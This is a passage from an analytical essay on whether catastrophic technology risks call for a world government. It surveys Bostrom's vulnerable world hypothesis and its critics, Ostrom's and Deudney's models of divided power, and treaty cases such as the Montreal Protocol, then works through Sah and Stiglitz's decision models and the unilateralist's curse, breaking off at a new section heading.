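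Critics Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace nevertheless treated Mittiga as a leading advocate of climate authoritarianism. He replied in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (Mittiga 2025) that emergency powers are legitimate only if no other workable option remains, they have a reasonable chance of ending the emergency, and governments use them no more than necessary. He also argued that a fully authoritarian regime like China's cannot earn legitimacy through climate policy alone. He prefers more democracy than exists now, including disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies with legal authority.

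Authoritarian climate policy struggles to meet the requirement that it have a reasonable chance of success. Mittiga knows of no study that shows a clear advantage for either democracies or autocracies, and annual global emissions have risen by more than half since 1992. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) reports that interests that profit from carbon can capture policy in both kinds of regime, so abolishing parliament would not necessarily end fossil-fuel companies' influence.

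Bostrom's argument supports an authority over states, which a dictatorship in each country would not provide. A country that cuts emissions bears the full cost and shares the benefit with the whole world, whether a dictator or an elected president governs it.

### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson admires Bostrom's work but doubts the danger is growing. In a 2018 post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that many people in technology believed small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking, but he had never seen anyone show this with a data series. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially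 up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon scored about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

This is good evidence against a steady trend up to 2018. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which needs only one bad invention to be true. In a hypothetical world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, the data would have looked just as reassuring in the summer of 1933. But if a reassuring record is such weak evidence, people have to judge the hypothesis mainly by what they think physics and biology allow.

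In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to comparing invention to a blind draw from an urn. Technologies build on earlier ones, he points out, so researchers could map where the dangerous ones probably lie. Governments could then restrict a few lines of research without watching everybody. But a detailed map would also help anyone looking for a weapon, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information.

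Hanson also worries that extreme, unlikely scenarios are a poor guide to policy, because it is hard to weigh those that favour more government against those that favour less. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of a stronger authority because he considers them already well known. Hanson would like people to look for new drawbacks too.

### Could a totalitarian world government last?

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, had already described one in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and Caplan asks why the main ones did not last. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened under new leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng in effect privatised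 farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan does not think the regimes fell because they governed badly, since Stalin and Mao were very secure while they starved millions of people.

Caplan thinks these successors lost faith mainly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that they can overthrow it. The future leaders of a totalitarian world government would have no better society to compare theirs with, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone.

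He estimated a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowered the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if that number fell to one. His estimates imply at most a 20% chance of a single world state.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's arrangements do. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but he worried that it might decay later, when no outside world remained to act as a safety valve. Bostrom also thought that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest, but Caplan doubted that anyone could keep such a lead long enough.

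If Caplan's figures are right, a world government would have to reduce the chance of equally bad catastrophes by about 25 percentage points over the period to be worth the risk. That is a large reduction but not an absurd one, since Ord, in *The Precipice*, put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, which would add up to 31% over two centuries at the same rate. However, a world government could not remove all of that risk, and both men's numbers are largely guesswork. Caplan admits that he has few cases to learn from and that the collapses of the Soviet bloc, being linked, count as roughly one. He also notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have often lasted a long time alongside freer neighbours, so a world government might become permanent without being totalitarian.

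Caplan grants that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. He mainly worries that exaggerated fears of doom will lead to an unnecessary world government. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over this prospect.

A world government might also serve people badly long before it became totalitarian. Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that people harmed by its policies could not move elsewhere, and that voters would know even less about its work than they do about national politics. James Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, considered objections like these one-sided. He thought that people who study catastrophe had a libertarian bias, and replied that anarchy has risks too.

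### Who would run the surveillance?

Cremer and Kemp object that the states with the most dangerous weapons and laboratories would also operate the cameras. Bostrom's own analysis partly supports them. He says rulers might kill much of their own population once AI police could crush any revolt and robots could do the work. But he adds that they would often have less reason to, because the police would already keep them safe and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a comfortable life.

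Caplan is less worried about surveillance than one might expect, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without a camera in every room. Hidden sceptics inside the party threatened such regimes, and he thinks better surveillance would do little to expose them. But party officials would presumably wear freedom tags too, and a future reformer like Gorbachev could then never safely confide in a friend.

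Ćirković thinks that oppression creates some of the people the cameras are meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and even if oppression doubled the number of people who wanted mass destruction, the same arithmetic used for halvings implies that the risk would rise by only about 8%.

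Bostrom has two replies to the fear of abuse. The first is that a careful system built in calm times might keep a frightened government from building a worse one after an attack. This is plausible, though the frightened government could also use the system already in place. The second is a design he calls "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates and each official sees only the information the job requires. This might work in a country with strong courts. It is harder to combine with a singleton, because an authority that can defeat every threat to its supremacy could presumably also overrule the parties whose permission it needs.

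## The case for common rules with divided power

Co-ordination means only that many people follow the same rules, which can happen with very little concentrated authority. Airlines, for example, follow much the same safety rules on every international route. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the standards but cannot enforce them. Each country enforces them on its own airlines, and other countries can turn away planes from a country that doesn't.

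Some scholars think the world could manage its worst dangers in a similar way, with rules that bind everyone but without a singleton. If they are right, the world doesn't need an authority strong enough to overrule its own safeguards.

### Ostrom and the value of many trials

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, spent much of her career studying how people share fisheries, forests and water. Conventional theory predicts that people will ruin these resources, because everyone gains if all limit their use, but each person gains more by leaving that to the others. On this theory, nobody will limit their use until an outside authority makes rules and punishes those who break them. Ostrom (2010) argued in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* that this is often false, because although free riding is common, a surprising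 number of small and medium-sized groups co-operate without waiting for an outside authority.

The word "polycentric" entered this debate in 1961, when Elinor Ostrom's husband Vincent and two colleagues applied it to American cities, where dozens of independent local governments often overlapped. Critics thought this was chaotic and wanted to merge the governments. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods, and never found a large department that gave residents better direct services than smaller ones in the same area.

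She thought such systems worked because their members could learn from one another. In October 2005, for example, 18 large cities sent representatives to London to see the results of its £8 charge on driving in the centre during business hours. If the charge had failed, only London would have suffered, and the other cities would have known not to copy it. A world government that imposed the charge everywhere at once would have had no city without it for comparison. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that a single higher authority would reduce redundancy, the spare capacity that lets one institution carry on when another fails.

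Trust matters as much as learning. People accept a burden more readily if they believe that most others are bearing it too, and that makes rules easier to enforce. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Ostrom argued that policies adopted only at the global level were unlikely to create enough of this trust. But small units can fail badly, and she wanted larger ones to step in when they do, for instance against a local tyrant or rich people who move to a tax haven to avoid contributing.

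Ostrom called a climate treaty a major and necessary step, but argued that doing nothing until governments signed one was the riskiest course. By 2010, the mayors of more than 1,000 American cities had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5% below their 1990 level. Ostrom admitted that local efforts like these had not yet produced a major reduction worldwide, and global emissions have risen since. She offers good evidence that separate authorities can learn, but much weaker evidence that what they learn will lead to large enough cuts in emissions.

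### Deudney's alternative to anarchy and hierarchy

States with nuclear weapons threaten to destroy each other, and the political scientist Daniel Deudney has tried to work out how they could be safe without a common ruler. In his 2007 book *Bounding Power*, he argues that security requires avoiding two extremes: anarchy, in which no authority stands above the rivals, and hierarchy, in which one party commands the rest.

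How much anarchy people can survive depends on how much damage they can do to one another, which Deudney calls "violence interdependence". Anarchy may be nasty but tolerable when it is low, but people need some form of government when it is intense. Ballistic missiles can reach almost anywhere in under an hour, so he thinks, as Hobbes would have, that the whole planet is now like a small neighbourhood full of heavily armed people.

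Deudney disagrees with Hobbes about the remedy. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own people, and nobody could flee from a world state that did so. He therefore proposes a third form besides anarchy and hierarchy, "negarchy", in which several powers restrain one another so that none can dominate. In an interview with Theory Talks (*Theory Talk #60*), he described the three forms as the corners of a triangle, which means states could leave anarchy without moving towards a world ruler. Most writers instead picture a line from pure anarchy to pure hierarchy, on which every step away from one is a step towards the other.

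His historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the American union from 1787 to 1861. The states had their own militias, the federal army was small, and each branch of government could check the others. But the limits on federal power also helped protect slavery for decades, and the period ended in a civil war over whether states could leave.

Deudney gives a more detailed plan in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024). A nuclear union would forbid everyone, including its own officials, to have weapons ready for use. Its members would dismantle their bombs but keep the means to rebuild them, at identical fortified sites that the other members could watch. A member that cheated would know that its rivals could rearm too. Rebuilding would take time, which would give other people a chance to object, and no single leader could decide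 to use a weapon. Each state would write matching limits into its own constitution, and courts could try individual leaders for breaking them. The union would have no general enforcer, and members could withdraw.

The right to withdraw protects members from a union that becomes oppressive, but a state that announced its departure during a crisis might set off a race to rearm. In an admiring review of *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi (2008) asked how the world could reach such an order without the violence and hierarchy it is meant to prevent. Deudney proposes getting there through successively deeper arms control.

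### The ozone layer

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

Any government could refuse to join, but members agreed not to trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. China and India joined only after richer members promised in 1990 to pay for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Members gave up their veto over tighter limits on chemicals already covered. A two-thirds majority can impose those limits on every member, provided it includes most of the developed members and most of the developing ones. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

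Each member reports its own production and trade every year, and a committee of ten members reviews cases of non-compliance. A government could send in false or mistaken figures. In 2018, however, American government scientists reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Neither group needed China's permission to measure the air. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

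Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the chemicals they agreed to control. The protocol's scientific advisers expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The protocol is probably the best evidence that binding global rules can work without a global ruler. But it was a fairly easy case, since a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell the substitutes instead.

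### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox was more centralised. The World Health Assembly, in which every member country has one vote, adopted the goal of eradication in 1959 and paid for a serious effort from 1967. Staff at the World Health Organization (WHO) set standards and sent advisers, but they could not enter a country that refused them. National health services did most of the work, using vaccine from the Soviet Union and the United States.

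In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for everybody, so his team improvised by vaccinating the people around each outbreak. This stopped smallpox there, and the campaign adopted the method elsewhere. Ostrom would probably have approved of a local experiment spreading in this way.

Governments were freer to refuse than villagers were. In the last years of the campaign in South Asia, vaccinators sometimes broke into homes and held people down. Searchers also offered rewards to people who reported cases. International commissions checked each country's claim to be free of smallpox, usually at least two years after its last known case. Smallpox killed roughly two million people in 1967. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980, while power was still divided among national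 governments.

### Hostile weather modification

The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote the 1976 ban on hostile weather modification. They presented identical drafts in 1975, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text the following year. The convention covers hostile techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects and leaves research and peaceful uses legal. Joining is voluntary, and more than half of the world's countries have not joined.

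The convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can ask for a meeting of experts or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The drop in research that Cremer and Kemp credit to the ban may have had other causes, since nobody had shown that making rain over an enemy's roads was worth the effort.

### When one cheat is enough

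None of these agreements had to stop a determined government from hiding a decisive weapon. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, a reply to Deudney, Craig argues that mutual restraint fails because a few nuclear missiles are easy to hide and could decide a war. He thinks no state will disarm unless it is certain that every other state has, and that only a world state with a monopoly on major weapons could provide that certainty.

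His main evidence comes from 1946. An American report, named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international agency inspect every country's atomic work and gradually take over American materials and knowledge. President Truman's advisers had recently learned of Soviet atomic spying and feared that Moscow would build a bomb in secret. Bernard Baruch then revised the plan so that the United States would hand over nothing until inspections were fully in place, and so that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Stalin already had an atomic programme, so accepting the plan would have invited the UN Security Council to act against his country, and Americans would have dominated the inspections. The Soviet Union abstained in the final vote, and the plan failed. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had said that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not enough.

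Craig explains persuasively why the plan failed, but the same history counts against his solution. If Stalin would not admit inspectors, he would hardly have handed his army to a world state. Craig accepts that rival powers would have to compromise to create such a state, but he does not explain why they would find that easier than disarming together.

Partial restraint has had some success in the meantime. Deudney points to the bans on nuclear weapons in Antarctica, in orbit and on the seabed, and to the large cuts in American and Russian arsenals around the end of the Cold War. He acknowledges that much of this has been undone, partly because the United States withdrew from several major treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Deudney blames governments for giving up on arms control rather than arms control itself, but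 a system with no enforcer depends on governments remaining committed to it.

Biological weapons are even easier to hide. While the Soviet Union was donating smallpox vaccine, it was developing smallpox as a weapon. It joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its programme. Western governments did not understand its scale until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

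### Delay and blame

Divided power also lets holdouts slow everyone down. Eight years passed between the vote to eradicate smallpox and the properly funded campaign. The disease was killing two million people a year, so starting the same campaign eight years earlier would have saved about 16 million lives. Politics caused only part of that delay, because the forked needle that made mass vaccination much easier did not exist until the 1960s. WHO had also put most of its eradication money into malaria, a mistake that a more powerful central body could have made too.

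The Montreal Protocol's members dealt with holdouts by restricting trade and offering money. This approach is harder to apply to climate change because nearly every industry would have to change, and the UN climate talks work by consensus among almost 200 governments. Ostrom's advice to start without the holdouts saves time but allows "leakage", in which a factory moves from a strict country to a lax one. This lowers the strict country's emissions without lowering the world's.

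With so many authorities involved, it can also be hard to say who is responsible for a failure. Under a UN scheme, factories in developing countries earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is a byproduct of making a certain refrigerant. Ostrom cites a finding that they could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, and some seem to have produced the gas mainly to destroy it. The refrigerant damages the ozone layer, so buyers of climate credits were in effect paying for more of a chemical that the Montreal Protocol's members had promised to phase out. The factories, the consultants who certified them, the UN officials and the buyers could all blame someone else. Under a single ruler, everyone would have known whom to blame, but they might have been unable to do anything about it. The European Union eventually stopped accepting these credits.

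### Which dangers divided power can handle

Common rules with divided power work best against harm that builds up slowly and is visible to outsiders. Several years of illegal CFC production delayed the ozone layer's recovery slightly, and there was time to find the source and stop it. Climate change, a milder version of Bostrom's hypothetical "worse global warming", is also slow and measurable. It is difficult to address mainly because of the cost of cutting emissions, which a world government would also have to persuade or force people to pay.

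The approach is weakest against his "easy nukes", weapons that a small group could make cheaply and use without warning. An engineered virus might already be in several countries by the time other authorities noticed it. They could still share vaccines and learn from one another's responses, but they would have failed to prevent the attack.

Real nuclear weapons fall somewhere in between. They can destroy a city without warning, but making them requires scarce material that gives off detectable radiation. Deudney estimates that the world's supply would roughly fill a high school basketball gymnasium, so a worldwide inventory is conceivable. But it would have to be extremely thorough, because the world has more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. Missing even 1% would leave about 5 tonnes unaccounted for, enough for about 1,000 bombs.

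## Which mistakes does each way of deciding make?

Anyone who decides whether a risky project may go ahead can err by approving a bad project or by rejecting a good one. Adding people who can each start the project usually makes the first mistake more common and the second rarer, while adding people who can each stop it usually does the reverse. The economists Sah and Stiglitz showed this with a small mathematical model in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). They wrote mainly about firms and economies, but they thought the model had direct implications for politics too.

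### Two reviewers

Suppose a reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. Reviewers have some judgement, so p₁ is larger than p₂. They make their mistakes independently and tell one another only yes or no.

In a chain of approvals, both reviewers must agree, so a project passes with probability p × p, or p². Under independent approvals, it fails only if both reject it, which has probability (1 − p)². It therefore passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p). If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.3, the results are:

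| Who decides | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two reviewers | 96% | 51% |
| One person | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two reviewers | 64% | 9% |
| A majority of three | 89.6% | 21.6% |

A chain and independent approvals give different results only when the two reviewers disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Independent approvals let those disputed projects through, and a chain stops them. So the chain is better if the disputed projects do more harm than good on average. Let a be the share of projects that are good, x₁ the gain from a good one and x₂ the loss from a bad one. The chain is better when

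a·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − a)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂)

If nine projects in ten are good, the condition becomes 0.144x₁ < 0.021x₂, so the chain is better when a bad project loses more than about 6.9 times what a good one gains. Below that, letting either reviewer approve is better, even though more bad projects get through.

A single decision-maker's results are exactly halfway between those of the two-person structures. So if a second opinion takes no extra time or money, at least one of them does as well as a single decision-maker or better, whatever the gains and losses.

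More reviewers can reduce both mistakes. For example, if a project needs approval from both members of either of two pairs, 87% of good projects and 17% of bad ones pass. Replacing each reviewer with such a group of four takes 16 people and passes 94% of good projects and 6% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz showed that enough layers would make decisions perfect, and that only the cost of the reviews prevents this.

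### When a bad project could be a disaster

Suppose nine in ten projects are still good, but a bad one loses as much as a thousand good ones gain. The best chain then has seven reviewers. It approves only about 0.02% of bad projects but rejects 79% of good ones.

A committee can do better by requiring a large majority instead of unanimity. If eight of ten members must agree, the committee approves 68% of good projects and 0.16% of bad ones, and its expected gain is about 2.7 times that of the seven-person chain. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz proved that requiring more than a simple majority is best when, as here, the possible losses outweigh the possible gains across all the projects on offer and reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one.

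If the possible loss is as large as extinction, the best policy under this calculation is to approve nothing that any reviewer could have misjudged. That may be sensible for an experiment with modest benefits, but the same policy could block a vaccine against a deadly pandemic, which could itself be disastrous.

These numbers also depend on reviewers keeping the same standards however they are organised. In an earlier working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be. Under independent approvals they become stricter, because a project that one of them rejects may still get past the other. In an example with equal gains and losses, independent approvals were better when fewer than half the projects were good. With fixed standards, a chain would be better in that case. But reviewers' errors in the example were limited in size,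 so a strict reviewer could set a standard that no bad project would meet, which is impossible for an invention whose danger nobody suspects.

The same paper also shows that a few terrible projects can make it relatively better to let each reviewer approve projects independently. This holds when a reviewer's chance of approving a project falls steadily as the project gets worse, because any reviewer will probably reject the terrible ones and a second veto adds little. The result is reassuring about an openly murderous weapons programme, but much less so about Bostrom's "surprising strangelets", where the worst project looks as good as the rest.

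### One-person rule is different from a chain

Sah and Stiglitz call a chain a "hierarchy" and independent approvals a "polyarchy". A dictator who needs nobody's consent is a single reviewer, as is an American president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, so their result for hierarchies doesn't show that dictators are good at avoiding disasters. With the numbers above, a single reviewer approves 30% of bad projects, more than three times as many as a chain of two. If the dictator's ministers must also sign but the dictator can dismiss anyone who refuses, there is still only one reviewer.

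Bostrom's argument for a central authority is stronger when the alternative is many actors deciding alone than when it is a rule requiring agreement. If ten governments could each start the same disastrous project, and each independently had a 30% chance of approving it, at least one would do so 97% of the time. Giving the decision to one world ruler would cut this to 30%, and requiring a second person's independent agreement would cut it to 9%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from stopping governments from acting alone. Someone must enforce the ban on acting alone, but the enforcer does not also need the power to approve exceptions.

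Raising an alarm is also a project, but here missing a true alarm is usually the worse mistake, since it may be fatal, while a false alarm may only waste an afternoon. If a warning must pass through five managers who each forward 80% of true alarms, only 33% reach the top. If any of five people can sound the alarm, more than 99.9% of true alarms go out, but so do 83% of false ones at the error rate used here. The same reasoning applies to many rescues, such as Foege's smallpox experiment in Nigeria, which could have failed without doing much harm.

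The best way of deciding depends more on the act than on the organisation. Several people should be able to veto an irreversible act, while many people should be able to give a warning or start a rescue without permission. A railway can do both by letting any passenger pull the emergency brake without letting passengers start the train.

Delegation is equivalent to real independence only if the superior firmly commits not to intervene, and the ruler of a singleton could always break that commitment. A superior who has the right to intervene also has a duty to do so when things go wrong, and must keep gathering information to know when that is. Sah and Stiglitz therefore called it misleading to argue for central authority on the grounds that a ruler can copy any of these structures by delegating, whereas separate powers can't easily turn themselves into a single one.

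Sah and Stiglitz also left out the time a long chain takes to decide, which matters because time may be short. They left out the effects of one organisation's choices on others too, though they thought these might strengthen the case for hierarchy. These effects are most of the problem when a project could kill people all over the world.

### Choosing the next leaders

The structure of authority also affects who makes the decisions. Sah and Stiglitz imagined an organisation with two positions, each held by someone competent or incompetent. In their polyarchy, each person chooses their own successor. In their hierarchy, the person at the top chooses both successors. They found that the hierarchy was more likely than the polyarchy to have two competent leaders, and also more likely to have two incompetent ones.

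For example, suppose a competent leader picks a competent successor 80% of the time, and an incompetent leader does so 40% of the time. In the long run, two-thirds of leaders are competent under either arrangement. When two leaders each choose one successor, both successors are competent 44% of the time and both are incompetent 11% of the time. When one leader chooses both, these figures rise to 48% and 15%, because both choices depend on the same person's competence.

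Sah and Stiglitz concluded that, if average performance is the same, a risk-averse society should prefer separate choices. The difference in this example is small, but it matters more if a single competent person could stop an irreversible act. Sah and Stiglitz also suspected that the advantage would grow once failing organisations could go bankrupt and disappear, though that helps only if other organisations survive the failure. They criticised Plato for recommending rule by the best people without considering how those people would choose their successors.

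### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic shows how a disaster can happen even when nearly everybody is careful. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish instructions for making a dangerous virus. All of them want what is best for the world, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would help. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance of that mistake and n is the number of laboratories. That is 40% for ten laboratories and 92% for 50.

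Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compared the unilateralist's curse to an auction in which every bidder guesses the value of the same object. The winner is usually the person who guessed highest, and has often paid too much. Similarly, under the curse, the most optimistic person acts for everybody. This can lead to mistakes even when nobody is selfish or biased on average.

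Their clearest historical example comes from Australia, where a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859, saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits, but their restraint made no difference once he had. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In a more recent case, closer to the hypothetical laboratories, David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from scratch and published a paper about it in January 2018. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, warned that the team's paper made it technically easier to create the related smallpox virus. Other researchers may have thought the risk too great, but their own restraint could not keep the information secret once Evans's team decided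 to publish it.

The curse also applies when any one party can block an action. If ten countries can each veto a useful treaty, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 40% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example, though they note that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes.

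### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. Under this principle, when many well-meaning people could each take or block an action alone, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting or blocking too often.

People can share and discuss their evidence. If that isn't possible, each person can ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and demand stronger evidence before acting. Or they can leave the decision to a law, a vote or a chosen person while continuing to disagree, which the paper describes as "comply in action, defy in thought".

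The chosen person does not have to be wise. In one of their examples, only the tallest member of the group may act. Suppose five people are considering a harmful project, and the harm is as large as the typical error in their estimates. If each acts on their own judgement, the project goes ahead 58% of the time. Letting the tallest decide reduces this to 16%, and a majority vote reduces it further, to 3%.

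It isn't obvious who should vote. A vote among the people able to carry out a project may leave out those who thought it so dangerous that they never acquired the means. It also leaves out the millions of people the project might affect. Cremer and Kemp make this complaint about existential risk in general. And if each country follows only its own laws, the one with the most optimistic government will still go ahead.

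Scientists have sometimes paused risky research without a ruler ordering them to. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on safety guidelines. But a voluntary pause works only if everyone able to do the research agrees to it.

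### Do people correct for the curse?

Perfectly rational people would correct for some of it by themselves, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how. If you could publish a risky paper that you think would do good, your choice matters only if nobody else publishes it. But if nobody else would, perhaps they all think it is a bad idea, which is a reason to doubt your own judgement.

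But if everyone reasoned this way and stayed silent, you would learn nothing from their silence and might as well publish. The solution is for each person with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. In the post's example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging the paper correctly, and each who likes it publishes with a probability of about 15%. With these numbers, a harmful paper appears 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone simply follows their own impression. A majority vote would let it through less than 2% of the time.

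In practice, people seem to correct too little for the possibility that others know more. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Participants often acted even when their own evidence only slightly favored acting.

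Baldava's 2025 computer simulation, *Unilateralist*, reproduced one of the games. A prize is in box A or box B, and each player gets a private clue of known reliability. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. With three players, it is best for a player to insist only if about 75% sure that the prize is in B, and people's behaviour was close to that. With 50 players, the best threshold rises to about 97%, but people would still insist at about 77%. If all 50 did so, the game's rules imply that the group would open B 94% of the time when the prize was in A. At the 97% threshold, this would fall to about 6%.

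Lewis and colleagues also found that people sometimes decline to act, even when acting looks worthwhile, because they do not want to be solely responsible for a bad result. This reluctance usually isn't enough to cancel the curse, but it did reduce excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. That is a reason to limit dangerous capabilities to a few people, so long as they expect to be blamed if things go wrong.

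Auctions provide similar evidence. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) includes results from an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman in which bids averaged 3.78, whereas fully rational bidders would have offered about 3.00. But *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* cites a study of federal auctions in which firms' bidding was impressively rational. Experience may explain the difference, since a firm that overpays learns from its losses and can bid again, which would be impossible after an extinction.

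### The record of people who acted alone

History does not clearly support the principle of conformity, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. In an earlier version (2013), Bostrom and colleagues conceded that their principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". The published paper drops Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak.

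"The Unilateralist's Curse" replies that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. It also suggests that past societies may have had so much pressure to conform that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance. In that case, the curse could have been useful then and be dangerous now. The 2013 version adds that the principle could help already powerful groups act together, and that society is better off when mafia bosses can't co-operate.

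A critic on LessWrong thinks the older pressures against acting alone still exist. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost promotions and prison, and gives Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis as examples of people who were right to act alone. The critic accepts that weapons technology calls for special caution but argues that people already understand its dangers.

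Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the mathematics but thinks institutions already control the problem in many fields. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because years of tests will follow. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of extreme harm, where such safeguards are missing or were not designed for the danger.

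Sah and Stiglitz's condition helps reconcile these views. Galileo's book would have done little damage if it had been wrong, so it was better to let any one astronomer publish. Semmelweis asked doctors to wash their hands, and if he had been wrong, they would have wasted some time. A record made up mostly of cases like these is good evidence for freedom of speech and research in general, but weak evidence about whether to let any one laboratory release a new virus.

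### Shared errors and hidden information

Almost all these numbers depend on people making mistakes independently, which they often do not. The scientists who underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb shared a mistaken assumption, so requiring approval from ten more people who believed the same thing would not have helped.

Suppose one bad project in ten fools every reviewer, while each reviewer still approves 30% of bad projects overall. A chain of four reviewers then approves 10.2% of bad projects, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent, and adding reviewers can't bring the figure below 10%. Shared errors also weaken majority votes. A commenter on the LessWrong critique gave the example of a population in which 90% take their opinion on some question from one guru, so the overwhelming majority reflects only one person's view.

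Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories always make the same mistakes, the chance that a harmful paper appears is 5%, the same as for one laboratory. The more people's errors coincide, the more every structure performs like a single decision-maker. A central authority that trains all its experts the same way could therefore lose much of the protection it expects from having several of them sign.

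The reviewers in the model can only vote yes or no, but real people can also explain what they have noticed, and one good explanation may be more useful than several votes. But explaining some dangers is itself risky, as it would have been for Szilard if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. People who discover such a danger may not know who else has discovered it, in which case they can't hold a vote.

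People may also hide what they know for their own reasons. Sah and Stiglitz ignored such incentives to study honest mistakes. If a junior official is afraid to disagree and always copies a superior's answer, a chain of two approves 30% of bad projects, the same share as the superior would alone.

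## Do warnings reach the people in charge?

Junior officials may copy a superior's answer out of fear, ambition, politeness or self-doubt. If they keep quiet because a ruler jails critics, the ruler could fix the problem by no longer jailing them. But if a superior's rank is enough to silence them, every organisation with ranks has the problem, including elected governments and good hospitals.

### How rank can block bad news

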